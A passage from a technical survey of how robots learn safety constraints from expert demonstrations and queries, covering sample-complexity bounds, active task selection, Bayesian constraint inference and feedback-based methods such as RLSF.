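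We can make this number much smaller without adding assumptions. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar learner, which predicts the choices of an agent whose goal is known but whose limits are not. The learner treats the hull of past choices as everything the agent can do. The paper proves that if the agent's situation varies at random, the $t$-th choice falls outside the hull with probability at most $2E/t$, where $E$ is the number of edges of the true set. A similar bound for CoCoRL follows from symmetry. If an expert also carried out the new task, there would be $k+1$ tasks in all, and at most $N$ of the experts could be alone at their corner, where $N$ is the number of corners. The new task is equally likely to be any of the $k+1$, so the probability that it needs an undemonstrated corner is at most $N/(k+1)$. For 100 corners, this bound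 reaches 5 per cent at 1,999 demonstrations.

We can reduce it further by looking at each corner separately. If a corner is best for a share $p$ of tasks, the chance that $k$ experts all miss it and the new task then needs it is $p(1-p)^k$. This is never more than about $0.37/k$, whatever the value of $p$. Adding up 100 corners gives at most 5 per cent once $k$ reaches 736. The actual number can be much smaller, depending on how often each corner is best:

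| Basis of the count, for 100 corners | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Theorem 3 | about 15,200 |
| Symmetry argument | 1,999 |
| Worst possible distribution of tasks | 736 |
| Every corner best for 1 per cent of tasks | 299 |
| One corner best for 96 per cent of tasks | 2 |

The last number is small because the learner may do badly on all of the remaining 4 per cent of tasks.

In the driving test, about 200 demonstrations were enough for high rewards. Theorem 3 doesn't strictly apply there, since the rewards depended on the driver's destination and speed, which the hull left out. The safe set also probably had fewer than 100 corners, since there were four features, each with its own upper limit. If drivers could reach every combination with each feature at either zero or its limit, the set would have 16 corners. For 16 corners, the theorem gives about 1,840 demonstrations, and the worst-case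 count above gives 118.

The theorem's number is too large to be useful for the grid worlds. The features are the whole occupancy measure, and a grid of 100 cells with five actions has up to $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{70}$, which are the corners when there is no constraint. CoCoRL's reward still approached the best safe reward, probably because many tasks had similar best policies and nearly optimal policies lost little reward. In a simpler test with a single state, Lindner and colleagues found that CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference.

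### A bound that gets worse as experts get better

Theorem 4 covers experts who are only noisily rational. They choose a safe policy $\pi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta G(\pi)}$, where $G(\pi)$ is its expected reward and a larger $\beta$ means a more rational expert. With $d$ features and discount factor $\gamma$, the theorem asks for

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\big)} .$$

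For four features, 100 corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives:

| Rationality $\beta$ | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 412 |
| 0.2 | about 22,700 |
| 0.5 | about 3.7 billion |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the required number falls towards zero, even though the experts then choose almost at random. As $\beta$ grows, the number rises without limit, even though Theorem 3 requires only about 15,200 demonstrations from perfect experts. This happens because the proof gives every corner the same minimum probability, low enough to cover the worst policy an expert might choose. More rational experts choose bad policies less often, so this minimum falls. They also choose the best corner for their task more often, but the proof doesn't account for this.

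The proof also treats a probability density as a probability, which is an error when policies vary continuously. A noisy expert then has no chance of landing exactly on a given corner, so the hull never contains the corner and the learner always loses a little reward. A correct version would have to allow a small loss and count demonstrations that come close to each corner. Theorem 4 is therefore not a reliable basis for deciding how many demonstrations to collect or how skilled the experts should be.

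### Testing the result on fresh tasks

Later theory has focused more on related questions than on the number of demonstrated tasks. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proposes two exploration algorithms and bounds the number of samples they need from the environment. A result from 2026 is more useful to a designer who has already trained a learner and wants to know how it will perform on new tasks.

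Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, test a fixed multi-task policy on tasks drawn at random. The designer chooses a required level of performance, such as a 95 per cent success rate. Their method makes a cautious estimate of the policy's performance on each task from several runs, then combines these estimates into a lower bound on the share of all tasks in which the policy reaches the required level. The bound accounts for the error that comes from testing a limited number of tasks and runs. The number of tasks needed does not depend on the size of the state space or on how the designer trained the policy.

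If the designer knows the performance on each task exactly and the policy passes every test, the theorem requires 69 tasks to show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails on at most 10 per cent of tasks. The number is this high partly because the theorem lets the designer decide after the test how many of the estimates to rely on. A test that fixes everything in advance needs only 29 tasks, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5 per cent. The earlier calculation required 94 tasks because it used the same data to choose among 1,000 candidates.

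In one experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues tested policies that crossed one of two slippery bridges, using 200 tasks and 1,000 runs of each. They also tested simulated walking robots and a robot that had to visit and avoid zones in a given order. The guarantees held in every environment and were close to the success rates the team measured over ten million runs.

The same reasoning should work for a learned constraint if the designer finalises the constraint first, then trains a policy under it for each fresh task and tests that policy. True safety is hard to measure because the designer doesn't have the true constraint. Someone has to watch the runs and recognise violations, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't have written down the rule. A policy also passes based on its average performance within each task, so it can pass even if some of its runs fail.

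### Variety before number

All of these bounds give numbers of tasks that are sufficient but may not be necessary. The 2,100 tasks are enough for any distribution of tasks, but ten well-chosen tasks may also be enough, as they were for Kim and colleagues in the maze. If they had drawn ten goals at random, with all ten equally likely, they would have had a 35 per cent chance of missing the bottom goal, and seeing every goal would have taken 29 draws on average. Only the expert heading for the bottom goal entered the lowest cell of the right-hand column, so a hundred more recordings of the other nine goals would not have shown that this cell is safe.

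The bounds are least informative about rare tasks, because these barely affect an average. Suppose one delivery in 100 makes the route through C worthwhile. A learner that wrongly treats C as safe enters a hazard in only 1 per cent of tasks, and it could pass most tests of average safety. The designer would need 299 random tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a delivery at least once. For a task that makes up a share $p$ of the total, the number needed is roughly $3/p$.

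If the source of tasks changes, none of the guarantees for new tasks hold, except that CoCoRL's hull remains safe. The guarantees depend heavily on random sampling. Jabbari and colleagues show that if an adversary instead picks each new situation and can specify it with unlimited precision, no learner can keep its number of mistakes finite in three or more dimensions. A robot's users are not adversaries, but they may give it tasks that nobody thought to demonstrate.

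A designer can learn more from what the demonstrations cover than from how many there are. For a hard constraint, the designer can check which cells the experts visited and which better routes they passed up. For a soft constraint, the designer can count the tasks where the constraint binds and the occupancy measures are linearly independent.

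## Choosing which task the expert demonstrates next

If the route through C is worthwhile for only a few deliveries, finding out whether C is forbidden may take hundreds of random tasks. With an optimal expert, a designer who can choose the task needs only one task, a delivery whose best route runs through C and otherwise through cells known to be safe.

A query is a request that the learner chooses, such as asking the expert to demonstrate a particular task. Queries can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the chosen tasks are not a random sample, so the designer still needs new, randomly drawn tasks to measure how safe the learner is on average.

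### Finding a penalty by halving

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who brings the same concerns to every task, such as staying healthy or obeying the law. They represent these concerns as a hidden reward $\theta_\star(s)$ for each state $s$. In a task with the known reward $R$, the person maximises the total of $\theta_\star+R$. If a wet cell has a hidden reward of −0.7, the person will stay on it only if the task reward there is more than 0.7.

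Adding the same constant to every hidden reward never changes which policy is best, so the learner can set the value of one reference cell to zero. It assumes that the other values lie between −1 and 1. It then designs a floor on which every other cell offers two actions: stay there for good, or move to the reference cell and stay there. The person stays in cell $s$ if $\theta_\star(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner chooses $R(s)$ so that either response halves the range of possible values. For the wet cell, the search goes as follows:

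| Task | Task reward for staying | Expert's choice | Remaining range of the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | leaves | −0.75 to −0.625 |
| 5 | 0.688 | leaves | −0.75 to −0.688 |
| 6 | 0.719 | stays | −0.719 to −0.688 |
| 7 | 0.703 | stays | −0.703 to −0.688 |

After $n$ tasks, the midpoint of the range is within $2^{-n}$ of the true value. Seven tasks give an error of at most 0.008, which meets a target of 0.01, while six would allow an error of 0.016. In general, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations.

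The number of tasks does not depend on the size of the floor, because the learner sets a separate task reward for each cell and can run all the searches at once. Seven tasks are enough for 100 cells. But each demonstration covers the person's choice in every cell. For those 100 cells, the person has to make 99 choices per task, or 693 in total.

### What the seven tasks assume

The learner must be free to choose both the reward and the dynamics, but few designers can rebuild a floor so that every cell has an exit straight to a reference cell. Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment in which the learner chooses only the task rewards. The learner sets the task reward to the negative of its current estimate of $\theta_\star$, so that it estimates all policies to be equally good. Any preference the person then shows comes from the remaining error in the estimate. With $d$ unknown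 values, this can take $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$ tasks, and the final accuracy depends on how much the possible policies differ. If two unknown values always affect every policy by the same combined amount, no task reward can separate them.

The search also depends on the person making no mistakes, because a wrong choice at any step makes it permanently discard the half of the range that contains the true value. In the seventh task, staying is better than leaving by only 0.003.

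More importantly for safety, the method infers a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, rather than a constraint with a threshold. If the wet cell is strictly forbidden, the person leaves in all seven tasks and the learner settles on a hidden reward of about −0.99. The learner would then enter the cell in a later task that offered a reward of 2. A hard constraint also doesn't require the halving. One task with a small reward for entering each doubtful cell is enough, because an optimal expert who declines the reward shows that the cell is forbidden.

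With a soft constraint, the search can fail completely. In the earlier one-state problem, the budget allows action $b$ half the time. The expert uses the whole budget whenever $b$ earns slightly more than $a$, and never chooses $b$ when it earns less. The expert's behaviour therefore changes where the two actions earn the same, so the search assigns $b$ almost no penalty. In a new task where $b$ earns more, the learner would choose it every time and use twice the budget.

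### When tasks arrive in any order

A robot's users normally decide what it does next, so Amin and colleagues also study a learner that does not choose its tasks. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes. The learner may never identify $\theta_\star$, since the same task could come up every time, but in that case it can copy the first demonstration.

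Let $x$ be the policy's occupancy measure over states, scaled so that its entries sum to at most 1. The policy's value is then $(\theta_\star+R)\cdot x$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that is certain to contain $\theta_\star$, and acts as if the centre $c$ were the true value. Suppose it makes a mistake and the person demonstrates a policy with occupancy $x^\star$. Under the true values, $x^\star$ is better than $x$ by more than $\epsilon$, but under $c$ it is no better. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

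$$(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\epsilon .$$

This tells the learner which half of the ellipsoid contains $\theta_\star$. It discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The learner never discards values very close to $\theta_\star$, so the volume cannot shrink forever, and the number of mistakes is at most

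$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}=O\!\left(d^2\log\frac d\epsilon\right).$$

For the maze's 100 cells and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 164,000 mistakes. If the hidden reward depends only on which of four kinds of cell the robot is on, the number falls to 267.

Amin and colleagues also prove that any learner makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary controls the same halving. It asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward in the middle of the remaining range, so the learner can only guess. With the proof's constants, this causes about 124 mistakes on average in the maze, far below the upper limit of 164,000.

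The bound on mistakes is worse if the person demonstrates single runs instead of whole policies. It then grows with $d^2/\epsilon^2$, so making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the bound about a hundredfold. In this version, the person starts each demonstration from the state where the learner chose badly, because a new run from the usual start might never reach that state.

Several papers improve on these results by a different measure, the total shortfall over all tasks. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient method whose total stays below a fixed multiple of $d$ however many tasks arrive. An AI system found the paper's main result. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the limit to a multiple of $\sqrt d$, the best possible rate,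 but did not show that its method runs in a practical time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved this rate in polynomial time, with a total of at most $12.75\sqrt d$.

To compare this with the older bound on mistakes, we need to rescale it, because the new bound assumes that the hidden vector has a length of at most 1, while in the setting of Amin and colleagues the length can reach $\sqrt d$. After rescaling, the total shortfall is at most $12.75d$, so at most $12.75d/\epsilon$ tasks can have a shortfall above $\epsilon$. For the maze, this improves the limit from 164,000 to 126,000. With four kinds of cell, the older limit is far better, at 267 compared with 5,100. Sakaue also points out that a finite total does not guarantee a finite number of suboptimal choices, since the learner could keep making smaller and smaller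 errors.

### Making the expert touch the boundary

Choosing a start and a goal is much easier than redesigning a floor. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose starts and goals to learn a hard constraint directly. They assume the dynamics are known and the expert prefers short, smooth paths. They represent the constraint with an unknown function $g$ that is positive inside the hazard, negative outside it and zero on the boundary.

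An expert who wants a short path bends it only where something is in the way. For each point on a demonstrated path, the program tests whether the known constraints can account for the path's shape there. If they can't, the point must lie on the boundary of the hazard, and the path's shape shows the direction of the hazard. The program then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points. This gives an estimate of $g$ everywhere, with uncertainty that grows with distance from the known boundary points.

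To choose the next tasks, the program works as follows:

1. It draws several plausible versions of $g$ from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each version, it finds the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
3. It looks for a start and a goal such that the expert's path should touch the boundary near that point.
4. The expert demonstrates these tasks, and the program adds the new boundary points to its data and repeats the process.

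The best start and goal depend on the shape of the hazard. If the boundary bulges outwards, like the side of a pillar, the program draws a line just beneath the surface and places the start and goal at the two points where the line leaves the hazard, so the expert has to go around the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, the program searches along a line perpendicular to the surface. The shape is unknown in advance, so the program requests a demonstration of each kind.

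Qiu and colleagues compared this with learning from random starts and goals. The table shows the share of test points that each learner correctly classified as safe or forbidden. The double integrator is a simple robot that the expert controls by accelerating it in any direction.

| Simulated robot and hazard | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, tilted rounded diamond | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
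| Unicycle, two ellipses | 1.0000 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle, hourglass | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass in three dimensions | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
| Double integrator, rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |
| Double integrator, three joined ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |

For the unicycle and the hourglass, choosing tasks cut the error from 5.1 to 0.4 per cent. The model learned from random tasks also classified most of the space correctly, but made more errors near the boundary. Two random points often have a clear path between them. The constraint then does not bind, and the demonstration adds no boundary points. The hourglass has a narrow waist that few random paths are likely to touch. Choosing tasks helped least with the rectangle, possibly because the Gaussian process favours smooth functions and represents sharp corners poorly.

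The method also did better than choosing tasks at random on an arm with seven joints, both in simulation and with a real arm and a physical obstacle. Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these tests because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. They show the errors in three-dimensional slices instead, so the evidence that the method scales to such problems is weaker than the evidence for the unicycle and the quadcopter. In the simulations, the expert was an optimiser that knew the true constraint. A person would probably leave some clearance around the hazard, and the learner would wrongly classify that clearance as unsafe.

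### The danger of informative tasks

A chosen task is useful because it brings the expert close to the hazard. The ideal path in Qiu and colleagues' method touches the boundary with no room for error, which is harmless in a simulator but not when a person is guiding a heavy arm past an obstacle. The halving search carries a similar risk, since the expert in the wet cell example stays on the wet cell in three of the seven tasks.

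Even the start of a chosen task may be unsafe. The program requires a start or goal to be safe by a small margin under the version of $g$ it is working with. The Gaussian process must also give the point at least a certain probability of being safe. Qiu and colleagues set this probability at only 0.55 for most points, and at 0.3 for the starts on lines perpendicular to the boundary. A start with an estimated 70 per cent chance of lying inside the hazard can therefore pass. (Their printed formula actually gives the probability that the point is forbidden, but the text makes clear that they mean the probability that it is safe.)

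The chosen points are likely to be close to these limits, because the program looks for the acceptable points nearest the hazard. If a start and a goal each had a 55 per cent chance of being safe, and the two were independent, both would be safe only 30 per cent of the time. The program can also choose points below the limits, because its search often treats them as penalties rather than strict requirements.

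With a human expert, the designer would need a higher limit and a way for the expert to decline a task. A limit of 0.95 would move starts and goals away from the hazard, but the expert's path might then miss the uncertain part of the boundary, so learning would take more demonstrations. If the expert declined a start because it was unsafe, the refusal would show that the state is forbidden, but the algorithm has no step for using that information.

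### Choosing the dynamics

A learner can also choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, for example by changing the weight of an object or the friction of a floor. This helps when learning rewards, because demonstrations under one set of dynamics may leave parts of the reward unknown. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any other dynamics. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) let the learner design a series of environments for the expert, but gave no guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner would need.

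Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide such a guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a finite list of dynamics, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a noisily rational expert with a known noise level. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations under each set of dynamics in turn. It then uses its estimate of the reward to calculate how much the expert's behaviour under each set would change if the weights changed slightly. It next requests a demonstration under the dynamics that reveal most about the weights it knows least about.

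With $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, the learner's loss of value compared with the expert is, with high probability, at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)$$

under every set of dynamics on the list. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed dynamics can reveal together, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for randomness in the demonstrations. The $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The guarantee requires that the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds and that $m$ is not too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps going through the list in order, the analysis gives a bound with the length of the list in place of $d_U$, which is worse when the list is long.

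Under dynamics that are not on the list, any part of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal causes additional error, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in order did after 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary, although the guarantee depends on it. In a separate test with ten very different sets of dynamics, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets was 0.126 without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, 0.165 for the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.196 for going through the list in order. Choosing between the listed dynamics brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

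### What would have to change for constraints

These guarantees concern rewards, and extending them to a safety constraint would require several changes. The learner would have to infer a cost and a threshold, and then find a new multiplier for each set of dynamics, since the reward an expert gives up per unit of cost can change with the dynamics. The model of the expert would also need to change, because this kind of noisily rational expert takes every action with some probability, including actions that a hard constraint forbids.

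The measure of information would also have to account for whether the constraint binds. If the expert has budget to spare, a small change in the cost does not change the expert's behaviour, so the demonstration reveals little about the cost, even when the dynamics are unusual. A learner could look for tasks whose combination of reward and dynamics it expects to make the constraint bind.

A guarantee about lost value would not be enough either, because a policy can lose little value and still break the constraint often. The learner would need a separate limit on constraint violations, both for its final policy and for the demonstrations it requests. In the maze test, the algorithm often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable cells had the same reward. In a maze with real hazards, this wandering could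 be dangerous.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests combining constraints learned under several dynamics. For a hard constraint, it may be simpler to collect demonstrations with only one robot, if that robot can make every movement the others can and can also brake harder. Such a robot can avoid the hazard from every state in which any of the others can, so it needs the smallest extra margin around the hazard. Its demonstrations would be enough as long as the tasks bring it close enough to the hazard for the constraint to bind.

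## Asking the expert about particular states

After the first two tasks on the robot's floor, two candidates remain. Both forbid A, and one also forbids C. If the learner asks the expert whether C is safe, the answer leaves only one candidate.

A full demonstration, like those Qiu and colleagues request, would show whether C is forbidden only if the task made C worth entering and the expert were close to optimal. Asking directly requires neither, because an expert who drives poorly and never goes near C can still know the answer.

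### What each kind of question reveals

A learner can also ask what the expert would do in a certain state, whether a run was safe, or which of two runs is better. These questions settle the status of C only under certain conditions:

| Question | When the answer settles whether C is forbidden | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is C safe? | Always | Judge one cell |
| What would you do next to C? | If the expert would enter C, or if entering would earn the most reward were C safe | Choose one action |
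| Was this run through C safe? | If it was safe, or if all its other cells are known to be safe | Watch a run |
| Which of these two runs is better? | If the run through C would be the better one were C safe, and the other run is safe | Watch and compare two runs |

In the first task, for example, asking the expert to compare the six-step detour with the eight-step route through C is useless, because the expert prefers the detour whether or not C is safe. Comparing the route through C with a safe ten-step route would show whether C is safe.

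The learner can ask the expert about a state or an action before the robot moves. It can ask about a run only after a simulator has produced one or the robot has taken the risk of carrying one out.

Yes-or-no questions about states suit hard constraints best. If the robot may cross a wet cell on one run in ten, the expert can't simply label the cell safe or forbidden, and the learner also needs to know the threshold.

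### When halving works

A learner that asks yes-or-no questions needs at least $\log_2 N$ of them to guarantee finding the right one of $N$ candidates, because no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. How close the learner gets to this limit depends on whether it can find questions that split the candidates evenly.

Suppose a wet patch in a corridor of 100 cells starts at an unknown cell and extends to the far end. There are 101 possibilities, including no patch. Asking the expert about the middle cell rules out about half of them, and repeating this with the remaining possibilities always finds the edge within seven questions.

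Halving fails if the hazard is a loose cable in just one of the 100 cells. Each question usually rules out only one candidate, so finding the cable takes about 50 questions on average and can take 99. Halving also doesn't help if any combination of cells may be forbidden. Each question then rules out half of the candidates, but there are $2^{100}$ of them, so the learner has to ask about every cell.

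Questions about runs make the cable much easier to find. Asking whether a run through half of the remaining cells was safe shows which half contains the cable, so seven questions are enough if the robot can make a run through any set of cells. With more hazards, the runs have to be shorter. If one cell in 100 is forbidden, independently of the others, a run through 69 unknown cells has an even chance of being safe. If one in ten is forbidden, a run has to be only six or seven cells long to have the same chance.

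*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) extends halving to questions about what the expert would do, which can have more than two answers. Melo and Lopes used this search to learn rewards, but it could also be used to choose between candidate constraints.

### Choosing the most uncertain state

Simple halving gives every candidate the same weight and discards it after one contradiction. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate how probable each candidate $F$ is, given the demonstrations $\mathcal D$:

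$$P(F\mid\mathcal D)\ \propto\ P(\mathcal D\mid F)\,P(F).$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability of $F$ before any demonstration, and $P(\mathcal D\mid F)$ is the probability that, under $F$, the expert would behave as they did.

On the robot's floor, suppose that each of the three cells has an even chance of being forbidden at first, and that the expert is noisily rational, as in Scobee and Sastry's model. Suppose also that the second demonstration is equally likely under every candidate that allows B. After both tasks, the probabilities are:

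| Forbidden cells | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 per cent |
| C only | 5.6 per cent |
| A only | 41.6 per cent |
| A and C | 47.2 per cent |

Four candidates remain instead of two, because a noisy expert could have passed up the shortcut by chance. Adding up the rows gives an 89 per cent chance that A is forbidden and a 53 per cent chance for C. The information in a truthful yes-or-no answer is

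$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the probability that the cell is forbidden. This is almost 1 bit for C and about 0.5 for A, so the learner should ask about C first. The answer would still leave an 11 or 12 per cent chance that A is safe, and the learner would need a second question to settle that.

A real map has too many candidates to list, so Bayesian methods sample them instead. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) describe one such procedure in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. At each step, the program picks a feature of the environment at random and either switches it between allowed and forbidden or slightly changes its penalty. It keeps the change if the data become at least as likely, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. The share of samples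 in which a cell is forbidden estimates the probability that it is forbidden.

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown consider being able to choose questions this way one of the main advantages of using a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Their method can also learn from individual state-action pairs, so it can use an answer to "What would you do here?" without a full demonstration. The method inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which led to safer policies.

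### Learning from comparisons

Papadimitriou and Brown use comparisons between runs mainly to save computation. Most methods for inferring constraints have to work out a new policy for every constraint they try. With comparisons, the program only has to add up the rewards and penalties of runs that already exist. If $R_i$ is the average reward per step of run $i$, including penalties for breaking the constraint, the usual model of a person's choice is

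$$P(i\text{ preferred to }j)=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i}+e^{\beta R_j}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

Even a complete set of such choices shows only which run is better, not by how much. Suppose one run is good, the second is bad and the third is slightly worse than the second. Papadimitriou and Brown found that the usual model did not recover the large gap between the first run and the other two. So they ask the person to sort the runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to give the relative size of the gaps. Sorting is also less work than comparing pairs, since sorting 30 runs into three groups of ten gives the program 300 comparisons.

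The result is a set of penalties. To use them as a constraint, the designer would have to turn them into costs and choose a threshold.

### Asking only what the task requires

The most uncertain state may be irrelevant to the robot's task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has to reach a switch but might dirty carpets, move boxes or open doors on the way. The robot knows that it is allowed to change some of these features and not others, but it is unsure about the rest. It asks about one uncertain feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, and it aims to minimize the expected number of questions.

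The method first finds every policy that could be the best safe one, depending on the expert's answers. It then ignores any uncertain feature that none of these policies would change.

In one of their examples, two routes lead to the switch. We can think of the uncertain features as carpets. Both routes cross the hall carpet, and then one crosses the left carpet and the other the right. The hall carpet has a 50 per cent chance of being allowed, and the others have a 60 per cent chance each. It may seem natural to start with the left or right carpet, because it is more likely to be allowed, but this takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the hall carpet takes only 1.7. If the hall carpet is forbidden, no safe route exists and the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about the left carpet, and about the right one only if the left is forbidden:

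$$1+0.5\times(1+0.4)=1.7 .$$

For larger problems, the program keeps two lists. One contains the routes, each with the uncertain carpets it crosses. The other contains blocking sets, which are the smallest sets of carpets that would close every route if they were all forbidden. Here the hall carpet is one blocking set, and the left and right carpets together are the other. The program then works as follows:

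1. It scores each carpet by its chance of being allowed times the share of blocking sets that contain it, plus its chance of being forbidden times the share of routes that cross it.
2. It asks about the carpet with the highest score.
3. If the carpet is allowed, the program deletes the blocking sets that contain it and removes the carpet from the routes.
4. If the carpet is forbidden, the program deletes the routes that cross it and removes the carpet from the blocking sets.
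5. It repeats these steps until one of the lists is empty. If no blocking sets are left, a safe route exists, and if no routes are left, none exists.

The hall carpet scores $0.5\times\frac12+0.5\times1=0.75$, and the others score 0.5 each, so the program starts with the hall carpet.

The paper's formula for the blocking sets requires each set to share exactly one carpet with every route, which can exclude some blocking sets. Suppose three routes each cross a different pair of three carpets. No set of carpets meets the condition, so the list of blocking sets is empty from the start, and the program would report a safe route without asking any questions. It would have to check that a safe policy exists before acting.

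A second scoring rule also considers how likely it is that any safe route exists. In the same example, suppose the hall carpet has a 90 per cent chance of being allowed and the others 10 per cent each. The simple score still ranks the hall carpet first, which leads to 2.71 questions on average. The second rule ranks one of the other carpets first, since both are probably forbidden, and this reduces the average to 2.09.

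Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on random 6-by-6-cell floors with 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 floors per setting. Roughly two or three questions were enough on average, and both rules came close to the best possible number. Finding the best question exactly took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, because each carpet can be allowed, forbidden or unknown, giving $3^{14}$ (about 4.8 million) states of knowledge. The two rules took far less time. On larger floors with 40 carpets, the second rule remained the closest to an ideal questioner that already knew all the answers.

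The robot asks few questions because it learns only what it needs for the current task. A new goal can require more questions, which a complete map would make unnecessary. On the delivery robot's floor, the learner would not ask about C during the first task because it already knows a safe route. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers that situation, in which the robot has a safe policy and asks questions only to find a better one.

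### Labels for unfamiliar behaviour

A person watching a car can often recognise a dangerous manoeuvre without being able to list the features that made it dangerous. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses such judgements in an algorithm called RLSF. The learner practises a task with a known reward, and between rounds an evaluator watches some of its runs and labels each run, or each segment of a run, as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

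The algorithm then has to work out which states were responsible. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action are safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of all its values of $p$. Over a long segment this product gets close to zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore copy the segment's label to every state in it and train a neural network on the copies. The best possible estimate is then

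$$p(s,a)=\frac{g(s,a)}{g(s,a)+b(s,a)},$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the numbers of times the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. The algorithm forbids the pair if $p$ is below one half.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a forbidden state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero. A safe state that appears in three safe segments and five unsafe ones has an estimate of 0.375 and is wrongly treated as a hazard. Such errors make the learner too cautious but not unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe under the ideal estimate is also safe under the true constraint, as long as the evaluator has seen every state. A neural network only approximates that estimate, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the trained system.

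To save the evaluator's time, RLSF shows only runs that contain at least a chosen number of new states. It compresses each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and treats a state as new if its code has not appeared in any labelled run. The number of questions falls automatically as the learner's behaviour stabilises. This method is simpler than asking about the runs where the network is least certain, because neural networks often give poor estimates of their own uncertainty.

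In one comparison, RLSF used labels for about 1,950 runs and did better than methods that chose 2,000 runs at random or by the network's uncertainty. Another test used 11 simulated benchmark tasks to compare RLSF with the best run of a standard learner that was given the true cost. RLSF earned at least 75 per cent as much reward in seven of the tasks, but half as much or less in the two where the robot had to push an object. In a pendulum task, RLSF never broke the constraint, while two other methods broke it in 40 and 49 per cent of steps, even though they received a label for every run.

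Labels for whole runs were enough in seven of the eleven benchmark tasks. In the other four, the robot touched small obstacles only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues had every step labelled separately. They did the same in a driving simulator, where the untrained car was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. In all the tests, a script with access to the true cost gave the labels. A person would find it tiring to watch and label 1,950 runs, and even more tiring to label single steps.

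### Exploring when the dynamics are unknown

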